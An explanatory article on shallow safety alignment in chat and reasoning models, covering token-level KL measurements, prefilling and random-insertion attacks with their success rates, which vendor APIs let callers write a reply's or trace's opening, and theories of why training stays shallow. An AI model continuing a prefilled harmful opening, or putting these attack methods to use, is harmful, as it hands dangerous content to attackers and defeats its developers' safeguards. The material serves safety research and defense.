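# Shallow safety alignment and early safety judgments in reasoning models

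## How safety training, reasoning traces and refusals work

Shallow safety alignment is a weakness in how developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named it in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, after finding that safety training had mostly changed the first few words of a model's replies. If a reply doesn't begin with a refusal, the model may go on to give the harmful answer. Developers have since turned to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Several newer methods train these models to decide whether to refuse or comply before they start reasoning or just as they begin. Whether these methods recreate the weakness in a new place depends on how the models generate text and on what counts as an "early" decision.

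### Text, one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, and the model runs again on the text with that token added. Each prediction therefore depends on everything before it: the user's request and whatever the model has itself written so far. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

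$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In ordinary generation, a model can't delete a token it has already written and can only add text that takes it back. The opening of a reply therefore has an unusually large effect on what follows. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and always sticks to that refusal. The other 1% of the time, it opens with "Sure, here is" and then complies in 90% of cases. Someone who simply asks gets the harmful answer in about 0.9% of attempts (0.01 × 0.9), while someone who can force the model to open with "Sure, here is" gets it in 90%. The model would still look very safe in a test that used only direct requests.

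### Safety training

Safety training starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token from a huge body of text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then produces scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. A base model also has no rule about harmful requests, so it continues them in whatever way its training text makes likely.

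To turn the model into an assistant, developers wrap each request in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows who is speaking. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model's first output token follows it directly. Developers then train the model in up to three ways, usually in combination.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. For safety, an example pairs a harmful request $x$ with a refusal $y$, and training lowers the loss

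$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the example reply before position $t$. Lowering the loss makes each token of the refusal more probable, given the request and the part of the refusal already in place. Trainers leave the request's own tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write replies and not requests.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on replies it has written itself. A scoring system gives each complete reply a single number, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second language model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. Trainers often subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts too far from its starting point. DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, went through a reinforcement learning stage with a dedicated safety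 reward model. Its developers trained this reward model on 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025).

Preference optimisation skips the reward model. The trainer supplies pairs of replies to the same request, one to prefer ($y_c$) and one to reject ($y_r$). For a harmful request, the preferred reply would be a refusal. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation, starts from how much training has raised the log-probability of a reply $y$:

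$$s(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training then widens the gap $\beta\,[s(y_c)-s(y_r)]$ between the two replies. $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the balance between fitting the preference and staying close to that copy. Each log-probability is a sum over the tokens of a reply, so a large change at a few positions can widen the gap as much as a small change at many.

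Training can continue after the developer releases a model. Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any further training of an existing model on new data, and customers often do it to adapt a model to their own work. It usually uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, it can also change how the model responds to harmful requests, intentionally or not.

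Commercial chat services often use separate filters to catch bad requests and replies. Shallow and deep safety alignment are properties of the model itself, not of those filters.

### Where a refusal can happen

A chat model, as the term is used here, begins its reply with the first token it generates. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, usually between a pair of tags, and then its final answer. It generates both token by token, and each token of the answer depends on the trace as well as the request.

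| Point in the output | Chat model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the first output token | The reply is about to begin | The trace is about to begin |
| During the trace | No trace | Any sentence may settle the matter |
| Between trace and answer | No trace | The answer may refuse or comply, whatever the trace concluded |
| During the reply or answer | The model may break off and refuse | The model may break off and refuse |

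Yamaguchi and colleagues count only one point for a chat model, the boundary between request and reply. That fits the refusals people usually see, which begin with the first word. But a chat model can also start to comply and then stop, as in the bottom row of the table. Qi and colleagues define a model as having deep safety alignment if it can recover from a harmful start in this way.

Safety training can also shape the reasoning trace. In deliberative alignment, a method used to train OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the model learns to recall written safety policies and reason about them in its trace. In a later reinforcement learning stage, a judge model assigns rewards that take safety into account.

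Commercial systems can depart from this pattern. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, a trace can also appear between calls to outside tools, so one turn may contain several stretches of reasoning. Developers who use Claude never see the raw trace; they get a summary of it or nothing. Some Claude models let the developer switch thinking off. Others always have it on, but Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says they may still answer easier queries directly. When a reasoning model does this, its output begins with the reply, as a chat model's does.

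### Writing the opening for the model

Prefilling means writing the start of a model's output for it. The model continues from there because it treats the supplied tokens like any others in its context. *Prefill Claude’s response*, an older Anthropic documentation page, recommended the technique for skipping preambles and enforcing output formats, though only with extended thinking off. Developers also used it to avoid unnecessary refusals. Starting with the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's interface returns an error when a request ends with a prefill. In its *Release notes* for October 2026, Anthropic also warned that prefills can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, its model for high-volume work.

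This makes prefilling harder for outsiders on one company's newer models. It doesn't protect open-weight models, which anyone can download, because whoever runs one controls all the text it receives and can write any opening into the reply or the trace. An attacker without that control can try to get the same effect by adding text to the request that makes a compliant opening likely. Random sampling will also occasionally produce a bad opening without an attacker.

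A prefilling attack on a reasoning model can put a harmful first sentence in either the reasoning trace or the answer. If the sentence is in the trace, the model can still recover in the rest of the trace or in the answer. If it is in the answer, after an empty trace, the model has about as much opportunity to recover as a chat model has. Two experiments that both report "prefilling attacks" may therefore test rather different things.

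### Three measures

KL divergence puts a number on how far one model's next-token probabilities differ from another's. For probabilities $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\parallel Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Take a harmful request, and pretend that only two tokens could begin the reply: "I", as in "I cannot", and "Sure". The safety-trained model $P$ gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The base model $Q$ gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If at some later position the trained model splits 0.55 to 0.45 between two tokens and the base model still splits evenly, the divergence is only about 0.005. Identical probabilities give zero. (Order matters: swapping $P$ and $Q$ at the first position gives about 0.51, so this is not a distance in the strict sense.)

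Researchers can compute the value at each position in any text, including a harmful reply that the safety-trained model would almost never write itself. This shows how much the training still affects the model once a reply has become harmful.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies. Qi and colleagues use the term only for tests with an attack, and call the share without an attack the harmfulness rate. Their test set has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and another language model, GPT-4, judges the outputs. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead use StrongREJECT, an evaluator that gives a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing a harmful reply is. They show the evaluator the request and the final answer but not the reasoning trace. A response with dangerous detail in its trace would therefore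 count as safe if the final answer refuses. This seems to be a gap for open models, because anyone running them can read the traces.

A model could score perfectly on all of these tests by refusing everything, so researchers also measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. Lambert reproduces a well-known kind of case from 2023, in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process, meaning stop a program, and the model lectures them on the ethics of harming living beings. A drop in attack success means little unless the change in over-refusal is also reported.

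### What "early" can mean

A safety judgment is a model's decision, stated or not, to refuse or comply with a request. People call such a judgment early for different reasons, and conflating those reasons causes much confusion.

One meaning of an early judgment is that an observer can detect it early. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the outcome from them. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used activations from just before the first token of the trace to predict whether a model would call an outside tool. The same method can be applied to refusals. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A good prediction shows that the activations contain information about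 the outcome, but not that the model has already decided. For example, if most requests about explosives end in refusal, a probe that has only learned to recognise explosives will still predict refusals fairly well.

Late in the reasoning trace, the model has already written out much of its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that activations probed at this point may simply contain information copied from that text.

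A judgment may also be causally fixed early, so that nothing the model writes afterwards changes the outcome. Resampling tests this directly. Yamaguchi and colleagues cut a trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and have the model write ten new continuations from each cut. If the continuations split between refusing and complying after one sentence but all refuse after two, the second sentence fixed the outcome for that trace. Another test changes the model's activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues take the average activations for each of two choices, subtract one from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model generates. If the choice flips, the signal can influence the choice as well as predict it.

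Resampling cannot always show whether a refusal was determined before the reasoning trace began. If every continuation from the bare request ends in refusal, the outcome may have been fixed in advance, or the reasoning may have led to refusal each time, and both would produce the same counts.

Testing whether later output can correct a wrong early judgment requires giving the model a bad opening, because resampling from its own good openings doesn't measure recovery. For example, two hypothetical models might each write a cautious first sentence and then refuse in all 100 resampled continuations. By the resampling test, both have settled their judgment after one sentence. But if that sentence is replaced with one that is eager to comply, the first model might comply in 95 of 100 continuations and the second in only 5, so only the second usually recovers.

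Some existing methods deliberately place the safety judgment early. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, puts a written safety assessment and a decision before the reply. The central question is whether a model trained this way can still correct a wrong judgment later. If it can, the early judgment is the first of several safeguards. If the early judgment is the only safeguard, an attacker needs to change only that judgment, much as prefilling changes the first words of a chat model's reply.

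Revision can also make a response worse. A model that can abandon a harmful opening during its trace may also abandon a sound refusal. Some openings are too cautious, as when a model mistakes the Linux question for a threat, and the model should then recover by answering. Since revisions should mostly be improvements, experiments need to count the sound refusals lost as well as the bad openings repaired.

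## Token-by-token measurements in chat models

The idea of shallow safety alignment rests on measurements that Qi and colleagues published in June 2024. They used Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, whose safety training they thought came closest to that of the leading commercial models. Both companies had also released the base models, so the researchers could compare each model before and after safety training.

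### Stock refusals

Given harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI test set, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". These openings could just be a stylistic habit, so Qi and colleagues tested how much they matter by writing refusal openings at the start of the base models' output and letting the models continue.

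| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B, harmful replies | Gemma-7B, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The safety-trained versions, with no opening supplied, gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time. A five-word opening therefore made the Gemma base model look at least as safe as Google's safety-trained version. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who write "I cannot" rarely go on to comply. An apology alone works less well, probably because it can introduce many things besides a refusal.

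This experiment shows that a developer could get nearly all of the measured safety by making a few opening words more likely, but not that Meta's or Google's training did only that. The scoring is also lenient. GPT-4 rated each output from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and Qi and colleagues counted only the 5s as harmful. A reply with some dangerous content could therefore count as harmless, and so could a base model's aimless rambling after "I apologize".

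### Blocking only the first token

A short piece of algebra explains how a model could pass a safety test this way. Let $h$ be one particular harmful reply to a request $x$, and split off its first token $h_1$:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Qi and colleagues consider the extreme case in which training pushes the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is then 0, so the model never produces $h$ when someone simply asks. But if a person writes $h_1$ into the output, only the second factor applies, and the model completes the harmful reply with certainty.

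A model with the factors reversed, 1 and then 0, also has a product of 0, but an attacker gains nothing by supplying $h_1$. A test that uses only direct requests can't distinguish these two models. To count as deeply aligned, a model has to keep $\pi(h_{>k}\mid x,h_{\le k})$ low after *every* number $k$ of harmful tokens, or at least up to a large $k$.

Real models don't reach exactly zero, because they give every token some probability. Whether an unlikely opening appears depends partly on the sampling procedure. By default, Qi and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.6, which samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 60%. If a single refusal token has a probability of 60% or more, no other token can be chosen, and the model refuses every time. When they varied the sampling settings, the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat reached 54.9%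 on HEx-PHI and 84.3% on another set, MaliciousInstruct. A harmfulness rate near zero may therefore be partly due to the sampling settings.

### How far training moved each position

The algebra shows only that shallow training is possible. To see where training had actually changed the models, Qi and colleagues needed harmful replies to measure on. They took the 330 HEx-PHI instructions and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, answer them. At each position $k$ in an answer, they gave the safety-trained model and its base model the same request and the same preceding tokens, and compared the two predictions for the next token:

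$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\parallel\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

In both families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. A few tokens into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model's predictions were nearly the same as its base model's. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) formalizes this pattern, defining a model as shallowly aligned if it is well aligned over the first few tokens but stays close to its base model, in KL divergence, at late ones.

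KL divergence, though, measures how much a chat model differs from its base model, not how safe it is. A low value late in the reply is worrying here because these base models comply with most harmful requests. It would be reassuring if the base model often broke off and refused. A high value can also come from a change in tone or formatting.

The curve can also mislead in the other direction, because small changes at many positions add up. Suppose that at each token of a harmful reply, the trained model has a 5% chance of breaking off, against 0.1% for the base model. If breaking off and carrying on are the only options, the KL divergence at each position is only about 0.15. Over 40 tokens, the trained model has an 87% chance of breaking off at some point, against about 4% for the base model. The plot would look fairly flat even though the trained model would usually recover.

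Position is also confounded with vocabulary. Words such as "I" and "Sure" appear disproportionately at the start of replies, so a high value there might be due more to the words than to their position. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) offers a way to separate the two, using 500 outputs that the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote in response to harmful prompts. For each common token, the analysis subtracts the average divergence of the positions where that token occurs and treats the remainder as the token's own contribution. The comparison model is the same base model with a safety prompt in front of it, so the divergence measures distance from the model's predictions under that prompt, which is closer to what a safety researcher wants to know than distance from an untrained model.

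### Compliance after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues tested the behaviour directly by prefilling. They supplied the first $k$ tokens of each harmful answer in the same 330 pairs and let the safety-trained model continue. With no tokens supplied, the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat was close to zero.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Attack success rate, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
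| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Most of the damage comes from the first five tokens, and the next 35 add only about 15 percentage points. This fits the KL curve, since a model whose safety training is concentrated in the opening tokens has little protection left once they are bypassed.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the KL curve because it changes only the opening and keeps the request the same, so the opening must have caused the extra compliance. It doesn't show what happened in the other 43% of cases at 40 tokens. Some of those replies may be real recoveries, and others may be harmful continuations that fell short of the judge's top score.

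The indirect attack uses a program to search for text that makes an agreeable opening likely when added to the request. It succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat in 36.5% of HEx-PHI cases and 65.6% of cases from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues also trained the model to refuse after harmful openings. Divergence at later tokens then rose and prefilling became much less effective, so the two measurements changed together, at least in this one model.

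### Newer models and other curves

Llama 2 came out in 2023 and Gemma in early 2024, so both are old by the field's standards. Later measurements mostly find the same concentration at the start of the response, with some complications.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) plotted the KL divergence between base and aligned models by token position over 100 test samples, in an analysis not limited to safety. The models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens. Adding a simple linear layer to the base model brought the divergence there close to zero, but captured the changes at later positions less well. The layer removed the risk of unsafe replies in the paper's tests, but on average recovered only 58% of the gain on a set of maths problems and 78% on a test of truthfulness. If that holds generally, refusal is among the easier things that training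 teaches, in that it changes relatively few tokens in a relatively simple way.

The evidence on Llama 3 is less clear. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counted "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. At the first three positions, it found 45 after harmful requests with adversarial openings and 30 after ordinary instructions. From position 15 on, it found 35 and 25. The paper interprets the decline as confirming shallow alignment, and the tokens themselves as places where training was incomplete. But a token can only be base-favored if the aligned model gives it less probability, so a high count could equally mean that training changed the model a lot at those positions. The paper also compares the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model, so some of the gap may come from differences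 between the two releases.

Prefilling results are easier to interpret. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested models on AdvBench by starting their responses with harmful text of different lengths. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper describes as deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 prefilled tokens. Anthropic allowed prefilling only with extended thinking off, so this was in effect a test of Claude as a chat model. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that every major open-weight model family it tested was still vulnerable, though some reasoning models were more resistant than others.

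Two curves from late 2026 look different from Qi and colleagues'. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which introduces a method for training reasoning models on safety, reports that divergence from the base model is high on safety data and stays high through the reasoning and the final answer, while on general data it stays very low. Deep alignment should produce this pattern when the measured text is a harmful reply. If the text is a safe reply, the sustained divergence shows that the model now reasons differently about such requests, but it gives little evidence about recovery.

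In *ShallowDefend*, the model writes a safety assessment and a decision before replying. Its aligned and unaligned versions differ throughout the assessment, most of all around the decision token, and then gradually converge, so the divergence forms a hump. *ShallowDefend* concludes that this design has removed the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates. That seems too strong, because the divergence has moved to a later and wider stretch of text, and after the decision it fades much as it does after the opening of a Llama 2 reply. The fading might be harmless, since any model that has just decided to refuse can be expected to continue refusing, or it might mean that the aligned version behaves like the unaligned one after a *wrong* decision. Only a test that supplies the wrong decision can show which explanation is right.

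### Does refusal depend on reasoning?

Shallow alignment can also mean that a model refuses by recognising surface features of a request, without working out why the request is harmful. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) tested this by damaging a model's ability to reason and checking whether it still refused.

They began with attention heads, the model components that carry information from one token position to another. For each head, they trained two probes on its activations at the last token, one to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary factual questions and one to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to commonsense questions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the harmfulness probes were almost 100% accurate at every layer. The commonsense probes stayed near chance (50%) for the first 11 layers and rose above 60% only in later ones.

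Hu and colleagues then took those first 11 layers, picked the 10% of heads where the commonsense probes did best, and set their weights to zero. (They call the disabled parts "neurons", but they are whole attention heads.) Commonsense accuracy dropped sharply. Refusal barely moved:

| Model | Commonsense accuracy, before and after | Safe responses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.42% → 23.83% | 100.00% → 99.60% |
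| Llama 2 13B | 48.69% → 33.41% | 99.60% → 100.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.30% → 32.79% | 97.00% → 98.20% |

So these models can lose much of their commonsense ability and still respond safely to plain harmful requests. Hu and colleagues conclude that refusal doesn't depend on reasoning. They also cite as evidence two versions of Phi-4-Reasoning, a model with strong reasoning scores, which did significantly worse on safety than the models they trained.

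The experiment has some problems. The heads were chosen in layers where the commonsense probes performed at about chance, so the "best" 10% may owe their rank largely to luck. Disabling them might then have done general damage rather than removing reasoning in particular. Disabling the same number of random heads would help separate these explanations. A damaged model could also easily get a good safety score, because a separate classifier, Llama Guard, judged whether each response was safe, and a model too confused to give useful instructions would do well on that test. Without the over-refusal rate, it's hard to say how much of the model's judgment survived.

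The requests were also easy to recognise. Telling an AdvBench request from a trivia question takes little reasoning, whereas recognising a disguised harmful request might take a lot. Hu and colleagues attribute models' failures on disguised requests to the lack of reasoning, which is plausible, but this test doesn't establish it.

The test also provides little information about *token* depth. A model could break off a harmful reply at any point without reasoning and still count as deeply aligned in Qi and colleagues' sense. Another could reason carefully about the request before its first word, yet be unable to recover if someone replaced that word. Prefilling remains the more direct causal test of shallowness in tokens.

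### Who can still write the opening

Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic let callers prefill Claude's replies at the time, so the weakness wasn't limited to open models. Anthropic has since blocked prefilling on its newer models, but some older ones still allow it, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* still demonstrates it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same guide says that callers may invent *earlier* assistant messages. This gives them less control than a prefill does, because Claude still generates the first token of its new reply.

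Claude's reasoning traces are harder to tamper with. The API returns an error if a caller edits or reconstructs the thinking in the latest assistant message, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*. According to *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic encrypts this thinking and now also checks that the conversation before it hasn't changed. The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since August 31, 2026 on several other models. Anthropic says it does this to prevent distillation, in which other developers train their own models on Claude's reasoning without permission, so any protection against a planted opening appears to be a side effect.

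DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of DeepSeek-R1, allows much more. Its *Chat Completions API* describes a beta option that forces the model to start its answer with text from the caller. In thinking mode, the caller can also supply reasoning for the model to continue from.

| Access | Can callers write the reply's opening? | Can callers write the trace's opening? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, through Anthropic | Yes, with extended thinking off | No |
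| Claude 4.6 and later, through Anthropic | No | No |
| DeepSeek's models, through DeepSeek | Yes, in beta | Yes, in beta |
| Open-weight models on the user's own hardware | Yes | Yes |

Other companies offer the reply option too. Huawei Cloud offers it for DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that it hosts, according to documentation updated in August 2026. Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases* lists "anti-jailbreaking" among the reasons to use it. A business can write a safe opening for its chatbot's replies, which is a practical use of the method in the refusal-opening experiment.

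Google and OpenAI protect at least the reasoning trace. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes encrypted signatures on the model's thoughts. Callers who manage their own conversation history must send these signatures back so that Google can check they are authentic. OpenAI gives developers an encrypted version of the reasoning to pass back in later turns. Writing the start of the visible reply is a separate permission, and encrypting the trace doesn't by itself prevent a caller from doing so.

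Blocking prefills doesn't change the model itself, whose safety alignment may be as shallow as before. It also prevents outside researchers from using Anthropic's public interface to repeat the prefilling curve measurements on current Claude models.

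## Theories of why safety training stays shallow

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both train on whole replies, yet they mostly change the first few words of a refusal. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training text, in the way training updates a model's weights, and in how models generate text. The cause matters for reasoning models. If models fail to recover from bad openings because they rarely have to do so during training, then training that makes good openings more reliable also gives them fewer chances to learn to recover.

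### The sampling argument

Qi and colleagues gave an informal explanation alongside their measurements. People who write example refusals for supervised fine-tuning put the refusal first. It would be odd to write half a recipe for a poison and then decline to continue, so the training data contains almost no responses that begin to comply and then refuse.

Early in reinforcement learning, some of the model's replies to harmful requests start with harmful text and score poorly, so training makes refusal openings more likely. Once the model almost always opens with a refusal, nearly all its replies score well. Training then rarely rewards or penalises what the model does after a harmful opening, because it rarely writes one.

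Some algorithms make the shortage worse. The widely used GRPO has the model write a group of replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's score with the group's average. If every reply gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. *ShallowDefend* used 16 replies per prompt to make such ties less common. If 20% of replies open badly, about 97% of groups of 16 contain at least one bad opening. That share falls to 28% if 2% of replies open badly, and to 1.6% if 0.1% do.

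The argument explains why a model stops learning to recover from bad openings once it refuses immediately, but not why it learns immediate refusal before recovery. Bad openings are common at the start of training, so the model could in principle learn to recover from them then.

It also fits direct preference optimisation poorly, because the rejected reply to a harmful request is usually harmful. The model therefore trains on text that follows a harmful opening, even if it would never write that opening itself. The signal in preference data may itself be shallow. Qi, Qiu and colleagues report in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the features distinguishing preferred responses often lie in the early tokens.

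### A gradient analysis of reinforcement learning

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, works out mathematically which tokens receive a training signal. Let $\text{Harm}(y)$ be a harm score from 0 to 1 for a complete reply $y$, and let $h_t$ be the expected score given the first $t$ tokens, averaged over the ways the model might finish. Suppose the expected harm is 0.3 before the reply begins. It might fall to 0.01 if the first token is "I" and rise to 0.9 if it is "Sure". Later in the reply, the expected harm may be about the same whichever token comes next.

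Young proves that the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, depends on exactly these differences:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}]=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Each term is a covariance between the expected harm and the choice of token $t$, given the text so far. If the choice doesn't affect expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing. Young calls the average variance of $h_t$ across possible next tokens the *harm information* $I_t$, and shows that a position's gradient is at most a constant times $\sqrt{I_t}$. The last position with any harm information is the *harm horizon*. The gradient is exactly zero beyond it, so Young concludes that standard training, however well it is done, can't produce deep alignment.

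That conclusion is too strong, because the gradient is exactly zero only if the first few tokens determine how harmful the whole reply will be. A later refusal would then make the reply no less harmful, but in real replies, "Sure, here is" followed by a refusal is harmless. The bound is more useful than the exact result. It is an average over the model's own replies, so harmful openings contribute little to it once they are rare, which is the sampling argument in formal terms.

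Young proposes an extra penalty, applied to harmful partial replies from a separate source, when the model gives a low probability to tokens that would begin a refusal. This gives the model a signal about recovery even if it would never write such text itself. Beyond the harm horizon, a penalty of strength $\beta$ adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of a refusal token. If the base model gives such tokens a 1% chance, a penalty of 5 raises it to about 60%, which produces a KL divergence of about 2.1 at that position. Young also allows the penalty to shrink with depth. If it shrinks by 10% per token, the probability of a refusal token at the twentieth position is only about 2%. Young offers proofs for these results but no experiments.

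### The autoregressive-consistency theorem

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (June 2026) starts instead from the tendency of language models to continue a text the way it began. A base model that has already written "I cannot fulfill your" needs little training to finish the sentence. The paper formalises this in a theorem about supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

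Its main assumption is that after some position $t_c$, the base model is almost certain of each next token in the alignment data. Formally, for both refusals and harmful replies and for any small $\epsilon$, there is a $t_c$ such that

$$P_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon\quad\text{for all }t>t_c$$

The proof then has four steps.

1. A model computes a score, or logit, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits barely alter the probabilities. The matrix of these sensitivities has a squared size below $2\epsilon$.
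2. The proof assumes that changing the weights changes the late logits at a rate of at most $C$. The gradient of the late probabilities is therefore smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
3. The loss at each position is a negative log-probability, so its gradient is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself. At late positions this is less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$. Direct preference optimisation combines the same kind of term from the preferred and rejected replies, so the limit carries over.
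4. Each update may make the model slightly less certain of the late tokens. If the updates are small enough, it stays nearly certain, and the argument applies again at the next update.

After $K$ updates, the late probabilities differ from the base model's by at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon_2$, provided the learning rate $\eta$ satisfies

$$\eta\le\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon+\varepsilon_2}-\sqrt{\epsilon}}{\alpha KG}$$

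Here $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the loss gradient, and $\alpha$ depends on $C$ and $B$, where $B$ limits how sharply the late probabilities curve as the weights change.

The assumption of near-certainty doesn't hold in practice. The paper measured next-token probabilities for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful reply. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but later tokens typically had probabilities closer to 0.5 than to 1. The paper describes this as a soft version of the assumption, because the same thing can be said in many ways. But the proof relies on the probability of the exact token. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the limit in the second step becomes $C$, which is too loose to rule out anything.

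The learning-rate condition is also a problem because it limits how far training can move the weights in total, which would tend to keep *every* token's probability near the base model's. With $\epsilon=\varepsilon_2=0.01$, if the limits $C$ and $B$ also held at early positions, no early token's probability could change by more than about 0.04. Real safety training changes the first token's probabilities far more than that. So the theorem describes real training only if early logits are much more sensitive to the weights than late ones, and the paper assumes that training succeeds at the start.

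The idea behind the theorem led to a new attack called random insertion, which places a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and lets the model continue. It succeeded more than 75% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. A model can therefore be vulnerable well after the start of its response.

The proposed remedy is to train models to return to a refusal from wherever they are most likely to continue harmfully. For each training example, the method tries a harmful passage at 32 random points in a refusal. It picks the point where the model most favours continuing the harm over restarting the refusal, and trains the model to refuse from there. The paper compared this with training on plain refusals and with training on refusals that follow a harmful opening:

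| Further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Insertion attack, 25 tokens | Insertion attack, 100 tokens | Prefilling, 25 tokens | Prefilling, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Refusals after the worst insertion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

An attack counted as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens. Harmless rambling would count as a success, so the absolute rates may be too high. This probably doesn't explain the differences between rows, which are large. Training against insertions protected against both attacks, while training on harmful openings alone protected only partly against insertions.

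### The gradient-concentration account

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training signal weakens from one token position to the next. The November 2025 version, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, proposes two mechanisms. The first is that later tokens depend on more context, which supposedly dilutes their gradients. The second is that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

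Both mechanisms are doubtful. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, passes every token through the same number of layers, so the gradient from a later token doesn't pass through a deeper network. It also uses the same weights at every position, so early tokens have no separate parameters. Both mechanisms should affect pre-training too, yet base models learn to write long, coherent texts. There must be something specific to safety data that makes models learn so little from the late part of a reply.

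The paper adds that errors in early tokens accumulate. It defines the error at position $t$ as

$$\text{Error}(t)=\sum_{i<t}\epsilon_i\cdot\text{Influence}(i\to t)$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the KL divergence between the aligned model and its base model at position $i$. This seems to be the wrong way round. A model that safety training hadn't changed at all would have zero error, while a large and successful change to the first token would count as a large error.

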